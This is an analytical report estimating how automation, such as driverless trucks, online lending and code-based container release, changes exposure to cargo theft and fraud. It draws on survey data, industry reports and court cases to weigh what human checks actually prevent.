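Adjusting theft counts for the amount of trucking can reverse a conclusion. Carriers in Short and Murray's survey named California more often than any other state as a place where they had lost cargo. When the researchers divided each state's mentions by the miles tractor-trailers drive there, New Jersey ranked first and California's rate was about half as high. Texas, fourth by mentions, dropped out of the top ten. Thieves steal food more often than any other type of cargo, but carriers also haul a great deal of it, so a load of food may be less likely to be stolen than a load of copper.

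The nearest available denominator for the whole country is the number of trucks. The carriers that had thefts in 2023 and gave figures reported 555 incidents, or one for every 75.8 trucks. This overstates the rate for the industry because it leaves out carriers that had no thefts. Including them, under the same two assumptions as in the loss estimate, gives one theft a year for every 86 or 176 trucks. CargoNet's 2,646 confirmed thefts in 2025 equal one for every 1,043 trucks, although some of those thefts were in Canada and the truck count is from 2019.

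The survey doesn't include the number of loads each truck carries. A long-haul truck might carry 100 a year, or about two a week, while one on shorter routes might carry 250. Both figures are assumptions, and a carrier should replace them with figures from its own records.

| Source of the theft count | Trucks per theft each year | At 100 loads a truck | At 250 loads a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, high estimate | 86 | 1 in 8,600 loads | 1 in 21,000 loads |
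| Survey, low estimate | 176 | 1 in 17,600 loads | 1 in 44,000 loads |
| CargoNet, confirmed thefts | 1,043 | 1 in 104,000 loads | 1 in 261,000 loads |

The highest rate is about 30 times the lowest. Chance explains little of this spread, because a count of 555 would normally vary by only about 8% either way if the thefts were independent. The spread comes from not knowing which thefts go unreported, how typical the surveyed carriers were, and how many loads a truck carries.

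The loss per load is less uncertain than the rate. Assuming 100 loads per truck, the survey's rates and its average loss of $29,108 per theft give a loss of $1.70 to $3.40 per load. CargoNet's much lower rate and much higher average for 2025 give $2.60. The years differ, so the match is partly luck, but it makes sense if CargoNet misses mainly small thefts. The rate and the average should come from the same source, because combining the survey's high rate with CargoNet's 2026 average of $448,456 gives about $52 per load, which is at least 15 times too high.

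National rates are also a poor guide to the theft risk for particular goods. Verisk notes that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight. To estimate the theft rate for such equipment, a carrier needs to know how many similar loads travel on similar routes, and its own records probably contain too few thefts to give a reliable rate. Several carriers would have to pool their data on thefts and loads.

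### Freight with human drivers

Almost all the thefts in these figures involve freight that people drove, so the data can provide a baseline but do not measure an effect of automation. Four or five ordinary long-haul trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would cover Aurora's nearly 440,000 driverless miles in a year, and the country has about 2.76 million trucks. Driverless trucks can't have caused the fall in events in 2026 or the rise in losses.

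The baseline includes thefts from trailers that drivers had left unattended, so it isn't a rate for guarded freight. The published summaries divide thefts by place, goods and method, but not by whether anyone was with the load. If most thefts already happen when the driver is away, removing the driver will affect theft less than a reader would infer from the total.

A carrier that is about to automate can collect its own baseline data. For each theft, it should record whether somebody was in the cab, how long the trailer had been standing and who discovered the loss. It should record the same details for all loads that arrived safely, or at least a random sample of them, because it can't calculate a theft rate from thefts alone. Before the first driverless trip, it should also choose its definition of theft and its cut-off date for late reports. If it starts counting broken seals only after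 the drivers have gone, recorded crime will rise even if thieves behave as before.

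## Finding fraud in processes where nobody checks in person

Automation can remove people from procedures as well as from places. A booking, a release of goods or a payment that an employee once handled may now go through as soon as a computer receives the right code. The employee could seldom deter a fraudster, but could notice something odd and refuse. To estimate what the change will cost, a company has to find out where employees used to have that chance and how often they took it.

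### Walking through a process

A reviewer can follow one real transaction from the first request until the goods or money have gone, noting what the next person or system accepts as proof at each step. This is often a credential, which is anything that stands for identity or permission, such as a password, a release code, a company's registration number or an email from a familiar address. If nothing would stop a stranger with that credential before the goods or money left, the reviewer can mark the step as one where a credential alone is enough.

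Corrections and exceptions need the same scrutiny as the normal process. Designers may have planned the original booking carefully but given little thought to how a customer changes the delivery address, adds a user to an account or updates a phone number.

The source of each check's information also matters. Suppose a warehouse clerk would catch 20% of false pickups by looking at the papers, and a phone call to the carrier would catch 50%. If the checks are independent, together they catch 60%. But if the thief controls the carrier's phone line, the call catches none, and the false confirmation may persuade a doubtful clerk to release the load.

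### How a load of freight changes hands

A manufacturer with a large shipment to move often hires a broker, who advertises the job on a website called a load board. Carriers bid for the job, and the broker gives the winner the shipment details, as WABC's *8 charged in retail theft ring involving beef, copper and more* (2026) explains. Load boards let a broker quickly find a truck in a city where he knows nobody, so the broker and the carrier may never meet.

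Strategic theft takes advantage of the lack of in-person checks. The FBI's public warning *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes thieves who use deceptive emails to get into brokers' and carriers' accounts, then win real loads in a real carrier's name. Some of the drivers who collect the goods don't fully understand the scheme. The carrier may learn of the theft only when a broker asks about a missing load that the carrier never knowingly booked.

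The table applies the walk-through to a typical load, using the methods that the FBI and CargoNet have described publicly.

| Step | What usually counts as proof | Who could still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The broker awards the load | The carrier's registration and its account on a vetting platform | The broker's staff, if they know the carrier |
| The broker sends the pickup details | An email address or phone number on file | The real carrier, if it sees the message |
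| The warehouse releases the goods | The pickup details and the name on the truck | The dock clerk |
| Somebody changes the destination | A message from a trusted account | The driver |
| The truck delivers the goods | Paperwork and a signature | The real customer, who notices only that nothing has arrived |

A credential alone can be enough to get through each of these steps. People still work at most of them, but they usually see only what the credential shows.

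### Fictitious pickups

Claims Journal reports that fictitious pickups made up about 25% of CargoNet's incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. Their share rose mostly because other incidents became rarer. Similarly, in the second quarter, ordinary thefts fell from 488 to 378, while fictitious pickups fell only from 165 to 158, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026).

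The big increase came earlier, in the first quarter of 2023, when CargoNet recorded 1,375% more fictitious pickups than a year before (*2023 Q1 Theft Trends*, 2023). Warehouses and brokers can't have automated fast enough in one year to explain that. CargoNet attributed much of that quarter's rise in cargo crime to groups based in Southern California that used identity theft and similar schemes, so a few gangs had probably found a method that worked and repeated it.

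Overhaul, the rival firm, reports a much smaller share of deceptive pickups, at 10% of its 2025 incidents, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Cargo Thefts Continue to Climb in U.S. as Fraud Tactics Evolve* (2026). That would be about 260 for the year, whereas CargoNet recorded more than 300 in the second and third quarters alone. Overhaul may classify some deceptive pickups as thefts of full truckloads, which made up another 27% of its total. A company can better estimate how much of its own risk comes from fraud by classifying its own losses than by adopting either firm's share.

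### Stolen accounts, bought carriers and redirected loads

Verisk describes compromised business email as the main way into many of the most sophisticated thefts. A thief who gets into an email account can use its shipment details and contacts to choose a valuable load and write to everyone involved as somebody they trust. Some thieves may not need access to an account. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Cargo Theft Conspiracy* (2026), prosecutors allege that shippers received emails made to look like they came from real trucking companies.

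The FBI advises companies to verify each pickup through a second channel before releasing the load, but a phone call may not be enough. Before the July 4 holiday, Verisk (2026) warned that criminals had gained access to carriers' internet-based phone systems, which let them make and answer calls on the carriers' verified numbers. A clerk who calls the number on file could therefore be speaking to the thief. Verisk also reported that criminals had talked carriers into adding them as users on the platforms that brokers consult before awarding a load.

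Criminals have also bought carriers. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) describes sales through social media, online marketplaces and specialised brokers, with little regulation. The new owners use the company's good record to book loads, which they never deliver. A dock clerk who checks the truck against the papers will find that they match, because the truck belongs to the carrier named in the booking. Only someone who asks whether the company has recently changed hands is likely to become suspicious, and the freight broker is better placed to ask than the dock clerk.

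CargoNet recorded fewer of these cases in the second quarter of 2026, especially in California and Texas. Cargo security executive Scott Cornell said in FreightWaves' *CargoNet reports $304.6M in losses* (2026) that recent arrests might have contributed to the fall in cargo theft that quarter. Better vetting may also have helped. Verisk says that anti-fraud tools work and that criminals now have to invest in more elaborate schemes, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

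Some gangs had also reacted by going back to simpler crimes. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Organized Crime Drives Surge in High-Value Cargo Theft* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, CargoNet saw groups give up complicated fraud and steal unattended loaded trailers instead. A broker would record that as a success for its vetting, even though carriers would be losing more trailers to theft.

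A thief can also let the real carrier collect the load and then change the delivery address. Checks on the choice of carrier don't help, because the broker chose an honest one. The driver is usually the last person who could object. One driver did so when a fake dispatcher tried to change the destination from Georgia to California. Prosecutors describe both approaches in a federal case from June 2026. *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a group with a dispatcher abroad stole at least $10 million in goods from 2023 onwards. Its members allegedly impersonated carriers, altered addresses on shipping papers and removed tracking devices from the cargo.

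### The Manhattan indictment

In another case from June 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney announced charges against eight people accused of stealing goods from logistics facilities in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia. WABC reports that they allegedly got the details of winning bids from hackers, leased trucks and posed as the winning carriers at the warehouses. Prosecutors say they displayed those carriers' names and registration numbers on the trucks. No court has yet tested these allegations.

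FreightWaves' *Eight indicted in alleged carrier impersonation scheme* (2026) lists six thefts worth about $4.49 million in total (WABC reports nearly $5 million). Four loads, of lamb, cheese, beef and copper, were worth between $165,000 and $432,000 each. The other two were cigarettes, worth $709,000 and $2.6 million, and made up about three-quarters of the total. A gang like this could earn little for months and still do well from one valuable load.

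The thieves allegedly went in person to staffed sites and left with the goods. The indictment doesn't show how often dock staff stop this crime, because it lists only the six thefts that succeeded. The staff stopped none if the group made six attempts, but 90% if it made 60. Warehouses could record the trucks they turn away. Without such a record, nobody can tell how many attempts the staff stopped.

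The indictment is also not entirely independent of CargoNet's account of impersonation, since Verisk (2026) says that CargoNet's analysts worked with the investigators.

### Container terminals that release boxes against a code

European Union ports handle more than 90 million containers a year, and officials physically inspect only 2% to 10% of them, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*, a summary of a 2023 report by the European police agency Europol. At least 81 million containers therefore pass through without a physical inspection. A haulier needs a container's reference code to collect it.

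Drug traffickers hide cocaine or other drugs in a container of legitimate cargo and then need to get the drugs out of the port. Europol found that they corruptly obtain the PIN code for collecting the container, for example from someone with access to it, and arrange their own pickup. Europol calls this PIN code fraud. Unlike cargo thieves, traffickers don't want the legitimate cargo. Most of the harm falls on people outside the port, so a terminal operator that counts only its own losses will see little reason to pay for a better check.

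PortNews, reporting the same findings, notes that code fraud occurs in both automated and non-automated terminals. Traffickers used to rely on networks of corrupt port workers. Automation has sometimes made those networks harder to use, and a stolen code is a good alternative. If traffickers are making this switch, the insiders to worry about may now be office workers with access to codes rather than people on the quay.

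Europol's finding doesn't show how much automation matters, because code fraud could be rare at one type of terminal and common at the other. A fair comparison would count fraudulent releases per million containers at each type, on routes that traffickers use equally often. This count would still miss fraudulent releases that nobody detected.

Antwerp and Rotterdam have since been replacing these codes with digital systems in which one named company passes the right to collect a container to the next. A copied code then has no value by itself. However, an employee authorized to pass on the right, or an intruder in that employee's account, can still pass it to the wrong company. Ports may therefore develop the problem that American brokers have with email.

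### Automated lending in the Paycheck Protection Program

Researchers have better data on lending than on freight or ports, because they could examine nearly every transaction. From April 2020 to May 2021, the Paycheck Protection Program lent American businesses about $793 billion through private lenders to help them keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Banks made most of the early loans. FinTech lenders, which take applications online and screen them with software, made 5% of loans in the first round and 41% in the third.

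Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for suspicious loans by comparing the program's records with other databases. They used four main warning signs:

- the business was missing from the official register;
- several businesses at one home address had loans;
- pay per employee was unusually high for the industry and area;
- the number of jobs differed widely from the number the borrower had given to another relief program.

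None of these signs proves fraud, since two self-employed people can share a house and a clerk can mistype a number, but they are more convincing together. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that about 12% of loans had at least one sign. Among FinTech lenders, which made about 29% of the loans, the figure was 23%. The rate at the other lenders must therefore have been about 7.5%, or a third of the FinTech rate.

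One of the further tests in Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), an earlier draft of the paper, compared the number of loans in each industry and county with the number of businesses the Census Bureau counted there in 2019. If 300 businesses got loans where the Census had found 100, the researchers treated 200 of the loans as excess. By this measure, 35.6% of FinTech loans were excess, compared with 13.1% at traditional lenders. New businesses can explain only a little of the excess, because a business had to be operating by 15 February 2020 to qualify.

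Another test, based on felony records, is weaker evidence of fraud. In a sample of 150,000 borrowers, those who used FinTech lenders were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record. But a lender that accepts people whom banks turn away would have more such borrowers even if they were all honest.

Griffin (2022) told Congress that he also runs a firm that investigates financial fraud, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the loan records are public, and others can repeat most of the tests. The draft had a total of 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion, and the later figure is $64 billion, so it matters which version is quoted.

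According to the published paper, suspicious FinTech lending in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the program. In the draft, the share of FinTech loans with warning signs rose from about 10% to more than 40%, according to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. Some of the lenders with the worst records in 2020 expanded in 2021. They had little reason not to, because the government bore the loss on a bad loan and paid the lender a fee for making it. The three largest FinTech lenders each received more than $900 million in fees. Borrowers also had little reason to fear prosecution. By August 2021, the Justice Department had announced charges over 355 loans, about one for every 5,000 classed as questionable in the draft.

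### Replies to the lending study

Some critics think the study blames the wrong party. *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government told lenders to get money out quickly and removed their incentive to check borrowers. Griffin and his co-authors partly agree. According to CFO Dive, they wrote that the program lacked robust verification requirements and that fees encouraged lax lending. But banks worked under the same rules, so the rules can't by themselves explain why FinTech lenders had three times the rate of suspicious loans.

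Others point to the borrowers whom FinTech lenders helped. *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*, from the FinTech trade publication Future Nexus, cites Federal Reserve survey results in which one in four Black-owned businesses applied through a FinTech lender. It also reports that over 90% of large banks' lending under the program went to existing clients, compared with 30% for FinTech lenders. The draft cites other research that similarly found that FinTech lenders lent more in areas with fewer banks, lower incomes and larger minority populations.

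This seems to me the best of the replies because it addresses what the human check consisted of. A banker who has known a bakery for ten years knows that it exists and roughly how many people it employs, but he doesn't know this about a new customer and may turn him away. So the check kept out real businesses along with invented ones. According to Morning Consult, the study noted that the lack of human touch might expand access but also suit dubious lenders. It did not try to weigh the benefit against the fraud. A company that does so for its own process should count the honest customers it refuses as well as the dishonest ones it accepts.

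### Speed, remoteness and automation

People often blame automation for fraud that may come from speed or remoteness. A process is fast if it leaves no time to check, remote if the person deciding can't see the applicant or the goods, and automated if no person makes the decision. Each needs a different remedy. For example, bringing back a clerk will do little about remoteness if the clerk has to decide from the same email the computer processed.

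Speed does not explain the gap between lenders very well. Banks were quicker than FinTech lenders to make loans at the start of the first and third rounds, yet had fewer suspicious ones. They could be quick because they already knew most of their borrowers. Haste may still explain part of the 7.5% at banks, but to measure that, researchers would need similar loans the same banks made without hurrying.

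Verisk blames freight theft around holidays on short staffing and hurried decisions, but its figures are hard to interpret. Verisk (2026) counted 273 thefts around Labor Day, an American holiday in early September, over five years. The four working days around the long weekend averaged 48.5 thefts each over that period, and the three days of the weekend averaged 26.3. Verisk suggests that deceptive thefts fall over the weekend because they need staff to answer phones and release goods. If so, a closed warehouse is safer from this crime than an open one, and an understaffed warehouse may be less safe than either. However, the figures combine all types of theft, and some victims may not have discovered weekend thefts until Tuesday.

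In freight, remoteness is better supported than automation as a cause of fraud. Brokers and carriers who know each other only through accounts have little way to tell when somebody else has taken one over, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Dock clerks see the driver and the truck, but they won't get to know the drivers well if their company changes carriers every week, even if it automates nothing.

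Automation doesn't necessarily lead to fraud. KTVZ reports that the online lenders Square and Intuit had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans of any lender, and that the researchers did not consider online lending itself the problem. Square processes card payments and Intuit sells accounting and payroll software, so both could probably check many applications against records they already had. At the other extreme, two large FinTech lenders had warning signs on more than 45% of their loans. The draft also cites a study of mortgages in which FinTech lenders were faster than banks and had fewer defaults.

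Automation makes it easier to repeat a fraud. The FBI says that thieves have posted fake loads on load boards, sometimes in the tens of thousands. Griffin and colleagues found that loans from the same FinTech lender in the same county often had suspiciously similar amounts, job counts and industries. A loan officer who read five nearly identical applications in one morning might have questioned them. Software can compare every application the lender has ever received, which no officer could do, but only if the lender sets it up to do so.

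### Estimating what a person would have caught

The lending study can't show how many suspicious loans a person would have refused, because the lenders differed not only in how much they automated but also in their customers, records and incentives. The best test would take place inside one company. A lender could send a random tenth of its applications to an experienced employee, leave the rest to the software, and later compare the share of each group that turned out to be fraudulent. A broker could test phone calls before pickup in the same way. Either comparison should also count delays and wrongly refused customers, because counting only fraud would favor the stricter check.

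A company that can't run such a test can still review its old fraud cases. For each one, a reviewer should write down what a clerk would have seen at the time and whether any of it was wrong. It's best to mix in honest transactions and not tell the reviewer which are which, since almost anything looks suspicious to someone who knows the goods were stolen. Suppose 60 of 100 past thefts had a visible discrepancy, such as a misspelled address or the wrong truck, and clerks notice a quarter of these. A clerk would then have stopped 15 of the 100 thefts.

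Both numbers depend on the method of theft. Criminals who have bought the carrier have genuine papers and a genuine truck, so those cases add nothing to the 60. A company whose losses come mostly from such cases would gain very little from putting a clerk back at the gate. It could spend the clerk's wages on finding out who owns the carriers it hires.

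## Learning from incidents with driverless vehicles and delivery robots

A theft from a company that makes self-driving trucks could often have happened to any haulier, though it is easy to assume that the thieves succeeded because there was no driver. Driverless vehicles are still few, and each incident gets more press than an ordinary theft, so an estimator needs to read every report the same way.

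### Four questions to ask about an incident

1. What did the offenders take or damage?
2. Would a worker normally have been there?
3. Would that worker have stopped them?
4. How many similar trips passed without an incident?

The second question is how the incident compares with the same job done by people. A driver who leaves a trailer in a yard and goes home doesn't guard it overnight, so a theft from that yard is weak evidence about driverless trucks. The third question needs a realistic answer, since most people who notice a crime don't step in.

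Analysts can use probabilities to estimate whether a driver would have been present at a theft and would have prevented it. Suppose a driverless fleet has ten thefts in 50,000 trips. If a driver would have been present at 90% of the thefts and would have prevented 30% of those, the absence of drivers accounts for 2.7 thefts, or about one for every 18,500 trips.

This figure leaves out thefts that a driver would have made possible, because a driverless truck's records can't contain them. To find them, an estimator has to check whether each theft from an ordinary truck could have happened with nobody in the cab.

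### The PlusAI trailers

PlusAI develops self-driving trucks in California. In September 2026, thieves took two of its trailers overnight from outside its warehouse in Fremont. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* that at least one carried the logo of Nvidia, whose chips PlusAI uses. Each trailer held about 20,000 pounds of sand, which PlusAI uses to simulate the weight of freight. The thieves broke open the doors, found nothing worth taking and left both trailers in nearby Newark, where police recovered them the same day.

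A driver would probably not have been present when PlusAI's trailers were stolen, because they were parked without their tractors. HardverFokusz.hu's *Ellopták a PlusAI önvezető tesztpótkocsijait* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian technology site, says that the tractors were inside the warehouse and that manual locks secured the trailers outside. It gives no source, but TechSpot's *Thieves steal Nvidia-branded trailers expecting valuable hardware* (2026) also reports that the trailers were outside and that the thieves apparently brought their own cabs. A haulier with human drivers would have had the trailers in the same place while the drivers were at home. A night guard might have stopped the theft, but PlusAI's software doesn't replace night guards.

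Automation may also have contributed by making the trailer a more attractive target. The trailer carried Nvidia's name because of the companies' work on self-driving, and the thieves presumably thought it held chips. Painting over the logo might have protected the trailer better than putting a driver in the tractor.

On the fourth question, a PlusAI vice president told Rogelberg that nobody had stolen a tractor or trailer from the company since it was founded in 2016. One theft in ten years is consistent with a long-run rate from one every two years to one every 400 years. The rate would also depend on how many trailers were parked outside each night, and PlusAI probably had far fewer in 2016 than in 2026.

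Reports of the theft disagree about where it happened and how it was discovered. Maxwell (2026), in *More Than $11 Million In Nvidia Hardware Stolen From Truck*, describes a break-in at a warehouse in Newark, where the trailers were later found. Someone compiling incidents from the press could easily count this as two thefts, one in Fremont and one in Newark. Rogelberg says workers noticed in the morning that the trailers were missing, while TechSpot says the company found out when an executive's friend saw them and called to offer congratulations. In both accounts, nobody noticed the theft while it was happening.

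Thieves also take parked trailers from companies that have nothing to do with driverless trucks. In July 2025, cameras at a warehouse in Reno, Nevada, recorded thieves driving off at night with a trailer of Apple products and semiconductors worth about $15 million, according to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*. A manager discovered the loss on arriving at work. Electrek's *Tesla batteries stolen from Giga Nevada 11+ times since December* (2026) describes thefts of loaded trailers from the loading docks at Tesla's Nevada operations, nine of them in January. The PlusAI theft looks much more like these thefts than like a crime specific to self-driving.

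### Were drivers present when thieves took AI hardware?

Equipment for AI data centres became a frequent target for thieves in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* cites an NBC report that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of it in transit since June, and that one theft in Reno that year was worth $38 million. The security firm Overhaul told Fortune that thefts of AI equipment had risen 34% since 2024 and their total value by more than 110%, which means the average value per theft rose by roughly 57% or more.

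The largest case with a detailed public account began in Oakland, California, on 29 August. A truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware, reportedly worth $11.4 million, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The driver headed south, made several stops that each lasted hours, and at some point quit answering the dispatcher. Investigators traced the truck to San Bernardino County, then lost it.

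There was a driver, but nobody has publicly identified them. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, reports that police had not identified the driver or the carrier, confirmed the value of the goods, or established whether someone had impersonated a haulier. The victim reported the theft to Oakland police on 13 September, more than two weeks after the pickup. The driver may have been a thief, an honest person following false instructions, or another victim.

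Other thieves appear to have attacked the private security cars that some shippers hire to follow valuable loads. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes two shipments from Silicon Valley to Southern California that lost their escorts in crashes. In one case, a driver rammed the escort car from behind and fled. In the other, a vehicle hit the escort car and made it spin. Both trucks drove on and never arrived, and neither their drivers nor the goods have been found.

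The main source for the two cases is Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former detective. Wired, which first reported them, could not verify them independently. Two other people in the industry had heard of such attacks. One worked for Overhaul, which had issued an alert in June about an escort car hit from behind. Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* (2026) covers that alert, which probably describes the first of Pachuca's cases and so should not be counted as a third. Overhaul also said that investigators had not confirmed that the crash and the theft were connected.

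| Theft | Was a driver with the load? | Would an empty cab have made it easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer in Reno, July 2025 | Apparently not | Probably not |
| Trailers at Tesla's Nevada docks, from December 2025 | Apparently not | Probably not |
| Two escorted trucks, reported in 2026 | Yes, and both drivers are missing | Perhaps harder, if the drivers took part |
| Oakland shipment, August 2026 | Yes, but nobody has named the driver | Perhaps harder, if the driver took part |
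| PlusAI trailers, September 2026 | No | Probably not |

None of these thefts involved a driverless truck on the road. In the three where a driver was with the load, the driver didn't save it, and Pachuca and the two other industry sources suspect that the drivers in the escort cases were involved. Having a driver aboard therefore doesn't guarantee protection. But we can't tell from these cases how much protection an honest driver gives, or whether drivers endanger valuable freight more than they protect it, because the list contains only successful thefts. It would leave out an honest driver who saw a car following him out of Silicon Valley and drove to a police station, since newspapers would have had no heist to report.

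### Is a driverless truck easier to rob?

Insurers and their lawyers were arguing about cargo theft from driverless trucks before any company hauled freight across Texas without a driver. In *The impact of driverless trucks on motor truck cargo insurance_part 3*, McGinley (2016), an underwriting manager at the insurer XL Catlin, expected the trucks to reduce theft claims and therefore premiums, because drivers commit many thefts together with outsiders and a truck without a driver would need to stop only for fuel.

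Three years later, the law firm Kennedys argued in *Is automation the answer to insurers' nightmares?* that driverless trucks could lead to more thefts. It points out that one truck's promotional video shows thieves how to stop it. If the truck always brakes for an obstacle, thieves only need to put something in the road. If it always takes the most efficient route, thieves with similar software can work out where to wait. A human driver might see the trap and steer around it. Kennedys accepts that driverless trucks avoid long rest stops, when cargo is most vulnerable, so the two articles disagree mainly about what happens on the road.

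McGinley's claim about fuel is too optimistic. A truck also stops when it breaks down, has a flat tyre or waits at a terminal, and a breakdown at night on an empty road leaves the load unattended. He gave no figure for thefts that involve drivers, and the data since then are poor.

Kennedys is surely right that people can learn how to stop an automated vehicle. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet immobilised it until somebody removed the cone. They needed no technical knowledge, and the trick spread quickly online. But after stopping a truck, thieves would still have to open the doors and move pallets into another vehicle, or uncouple the trailer and attach it to their own tractor, while cameras record them and remote staff call the police. This would be risky on a busy motorway, but less so on a quiet road an hour from the nearest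 patrol car.

Short and Murray's report includes few violent thefts, which suggests that American thieves seldom stop trucks by force. The presence of a driver may be part of the reason. Threatening a driver is robbery and risks a fight, whereas emptying an unoccupied truck is usually theft, which carries a lighter sentence. Some criminals who would never point a gun at a person might be willing to block a driverless truck. If so, attacks on moving trucks could become more common but less dangerous to people.

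With no driver to bribe or threaten, thieves may target the remote staff instead or break into their systems. Trucking Dive reports that Aurora does not allow anyone to control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. Its remote staff can only make suggestions, which the truck's software may accept. This should prevent a hacker from driving a truck away, but it also means Aurora's own staff can't drive a truck to safety if thieves surround it.

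Remote staff also need a connection to the truck. Maxwell describes a Southern California crew charged with stealing as much as $22 million in goods over five years, including Nvidia chips. When police searched the home of two suspects in 2022, they found radio jammers. A gang that jams a driverless truck's signals could delay the alarm, although staff could treat the sudden loss of contact as a warning. A driver whose phone is jammed can still see the thieves and drive off.

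The Swedish company Einride makes driverless electric trucks with no cab. Knuttson (2026), in *Cab-less trucks face a real-world freight test in Ohio*, reports plans to test them on local roads with the haulier EASE Logistics. A thief could see at a glance that nobody was inside, but would have no driver's seat from which to drive the truck away.

The law may influence how much hauliers spend on preventing ambushes. Under a 1956 convention that covers international road haulage in much of Europe, a haulier doesn't have to pay for a loss it could not have avoided even with the utmost care. Kennedys asks whether a court would compare a driverless truck that stopped for a fake obstacle with a human driver. If so, the haulier might have to pay whenever a human driver could have escaped. If the court compared the truck only with other machines, the owner of the goods might bear the loss, and the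 haulier would have less reason to buy trucks that are harder to trap.

### Too few driverless miles to measure theft

Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, which is about 1,100 loads assuming an average trip of 400 miles. The earlier estimates for ordinary freight ranged from one theft per 104,000 loads to one per 8,600, assuming 100 loads per truck per year. At those rates, 1,100 loads would produce between 0.01 and 0.13 thefts.

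An operator with no thefts over this distance would therefore have learned almost nothing about how removing drivers affects theft. Even if driverless trucks were ten times as likely as trucks with drivers to have a load stolen, the chance of seeing no thefts in 1,100 trips would still be between 28% and 90%. The operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the theft rate is below about one in 370 loads. Doubling the mileage by the end of 2026 would not change this much.

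To rule out a doubling of the theft rate, Aurora would need to drive at least five million miles without a theft if the higher baseline is right, and about 62 million if the lower one is. It would probably need more, because some thefts would happen even if driverless trucks were no easier to rob.

The miles driven so far may not represent later ones either. Some of Aurora's trucks carried an observer who looked like a driver. Remote staff can also watch a small fleet closely, but the company will save money only if each of them monitors more trucks. Operators have so far said more about truck security than about how many thefts or attempted thefts they have had. Reports of failed attempts would be especially useful, since attempts are more common than thefts and show sooner whether criminals have become interested.

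### Attacks on robotaxis

People have blocked, vandalised and burned robotaxis, which have made far more trips than driverless trucks. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned at least five more Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

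Waymo gave well over ten million rides in 2025, so the Los Angeles fires amount to fewer than one per two million rides. This rate covers only those fires and leaves out broken windows, slashed tyres and graffiti, for which no operator appears to publish a count per trip. An average is also misleading for this kind of damage because the cars burned close together on a single day. A company that budgets for one fire every few months could lose several cars in an afternoon and then none for a year. It may also have to withdraw service from part of a city and lose the fares.

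A driver might have prevented the fires. A taxi driver would probably have avoided the protest or left when the crowd started attacking the car, and most people would hesitate to burn a car with someone in it. But rioters also burn parked cars. To isolate the effect of the missing driver, a researcher could compare robotaxis with both taxis and unoccupied cars on the same streets. Comparing them with taxis alone would confuse that effect with the effects of other differences, such as the company's unpopularity.

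Obstruction can also harm passengers. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. A human driver could have shouted at them, reversed or edged past. Nobody stole or broke anything, so an operator that counts only damage would leave this incident out.

Offenders can use robotaxis as well as attack them. CyberGuy's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* describes a burglar who took clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio in less than three minutes, put them in the boot of a waiting Waymo and rode away. A taxi driver might not have realised that this was a burglary, but could later have described the passenger. According to EVwire, police obtained a warrant for the account details and the car's camera footage, but neither identified a suspect, although the footage should have been better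 evidence than a driver's description. The investigator noted that suspects often book with stolen information or a disposable phone. Automation had removed a witness, and the studio suffered the loss rather than Waymo.

### Theft from delivery robots

Delivery robots are small, slow machines that carry meals or groceries along the pavement in a locked compartment. A person can tip one over, force the lid or load the whole robot into a van. In 2023, Los Angeles police arrested two men who had tried to steal a robot, after its operator, Serve Robotics, provided footage. Using a robot spares a courier from being robbed or injured, but it also means no courier is there to object.

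Operators do not appear to publish thefts per delivery, but some advertise the share of deliveries they complete, which sets an upper limit on the theft rate. If a company completes 99.8% of its deliveries, thieves stopped at most two in 1,000, and flat batteries, broken wheels and blocked pavements probably cause most of the failures. If meals are worth $25, even two thefts in 1,000 would cost an average of only five cents a delivery.

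The robot is worth more than the meal. If it costs $5,000 and thieves take one every 100,000 deliveries, that adds another five cents per delivery. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator should count stolen meals and stolen robots separately. The two kinds of theft also need different precautions, such as a lock on the lid to protect the meal and tracking and an alarm to protect the robot.

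Comparing delivery robots with human couriers is difficult because couriers also lose food. They leave bags on doorsteps, occasionally eat a meal themselves, and have their bicycles stolen while they are upstairs. A courier who stayed with the bicycle could prevent the theft, but delivering inside a block of flats means leaving it outside, a problem robots don't have because they have no separate vehicle. A fair comparison would count missing meals, stolen vehicles and injuries per 100,000 deliveries in the same neighbourhoods.

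### Protests, pranks and organised theft

The offenders in these incidents want different things, although press reports often treat all the incidents as attacks on robots. The activists with traffic cones opposed robotaxis and wanted publicity. A teenager who kicks over a delivery robot may want to make his friends laugh. Whoever took the PlusAI trailers wanted something to sell and gave up when they found sand.

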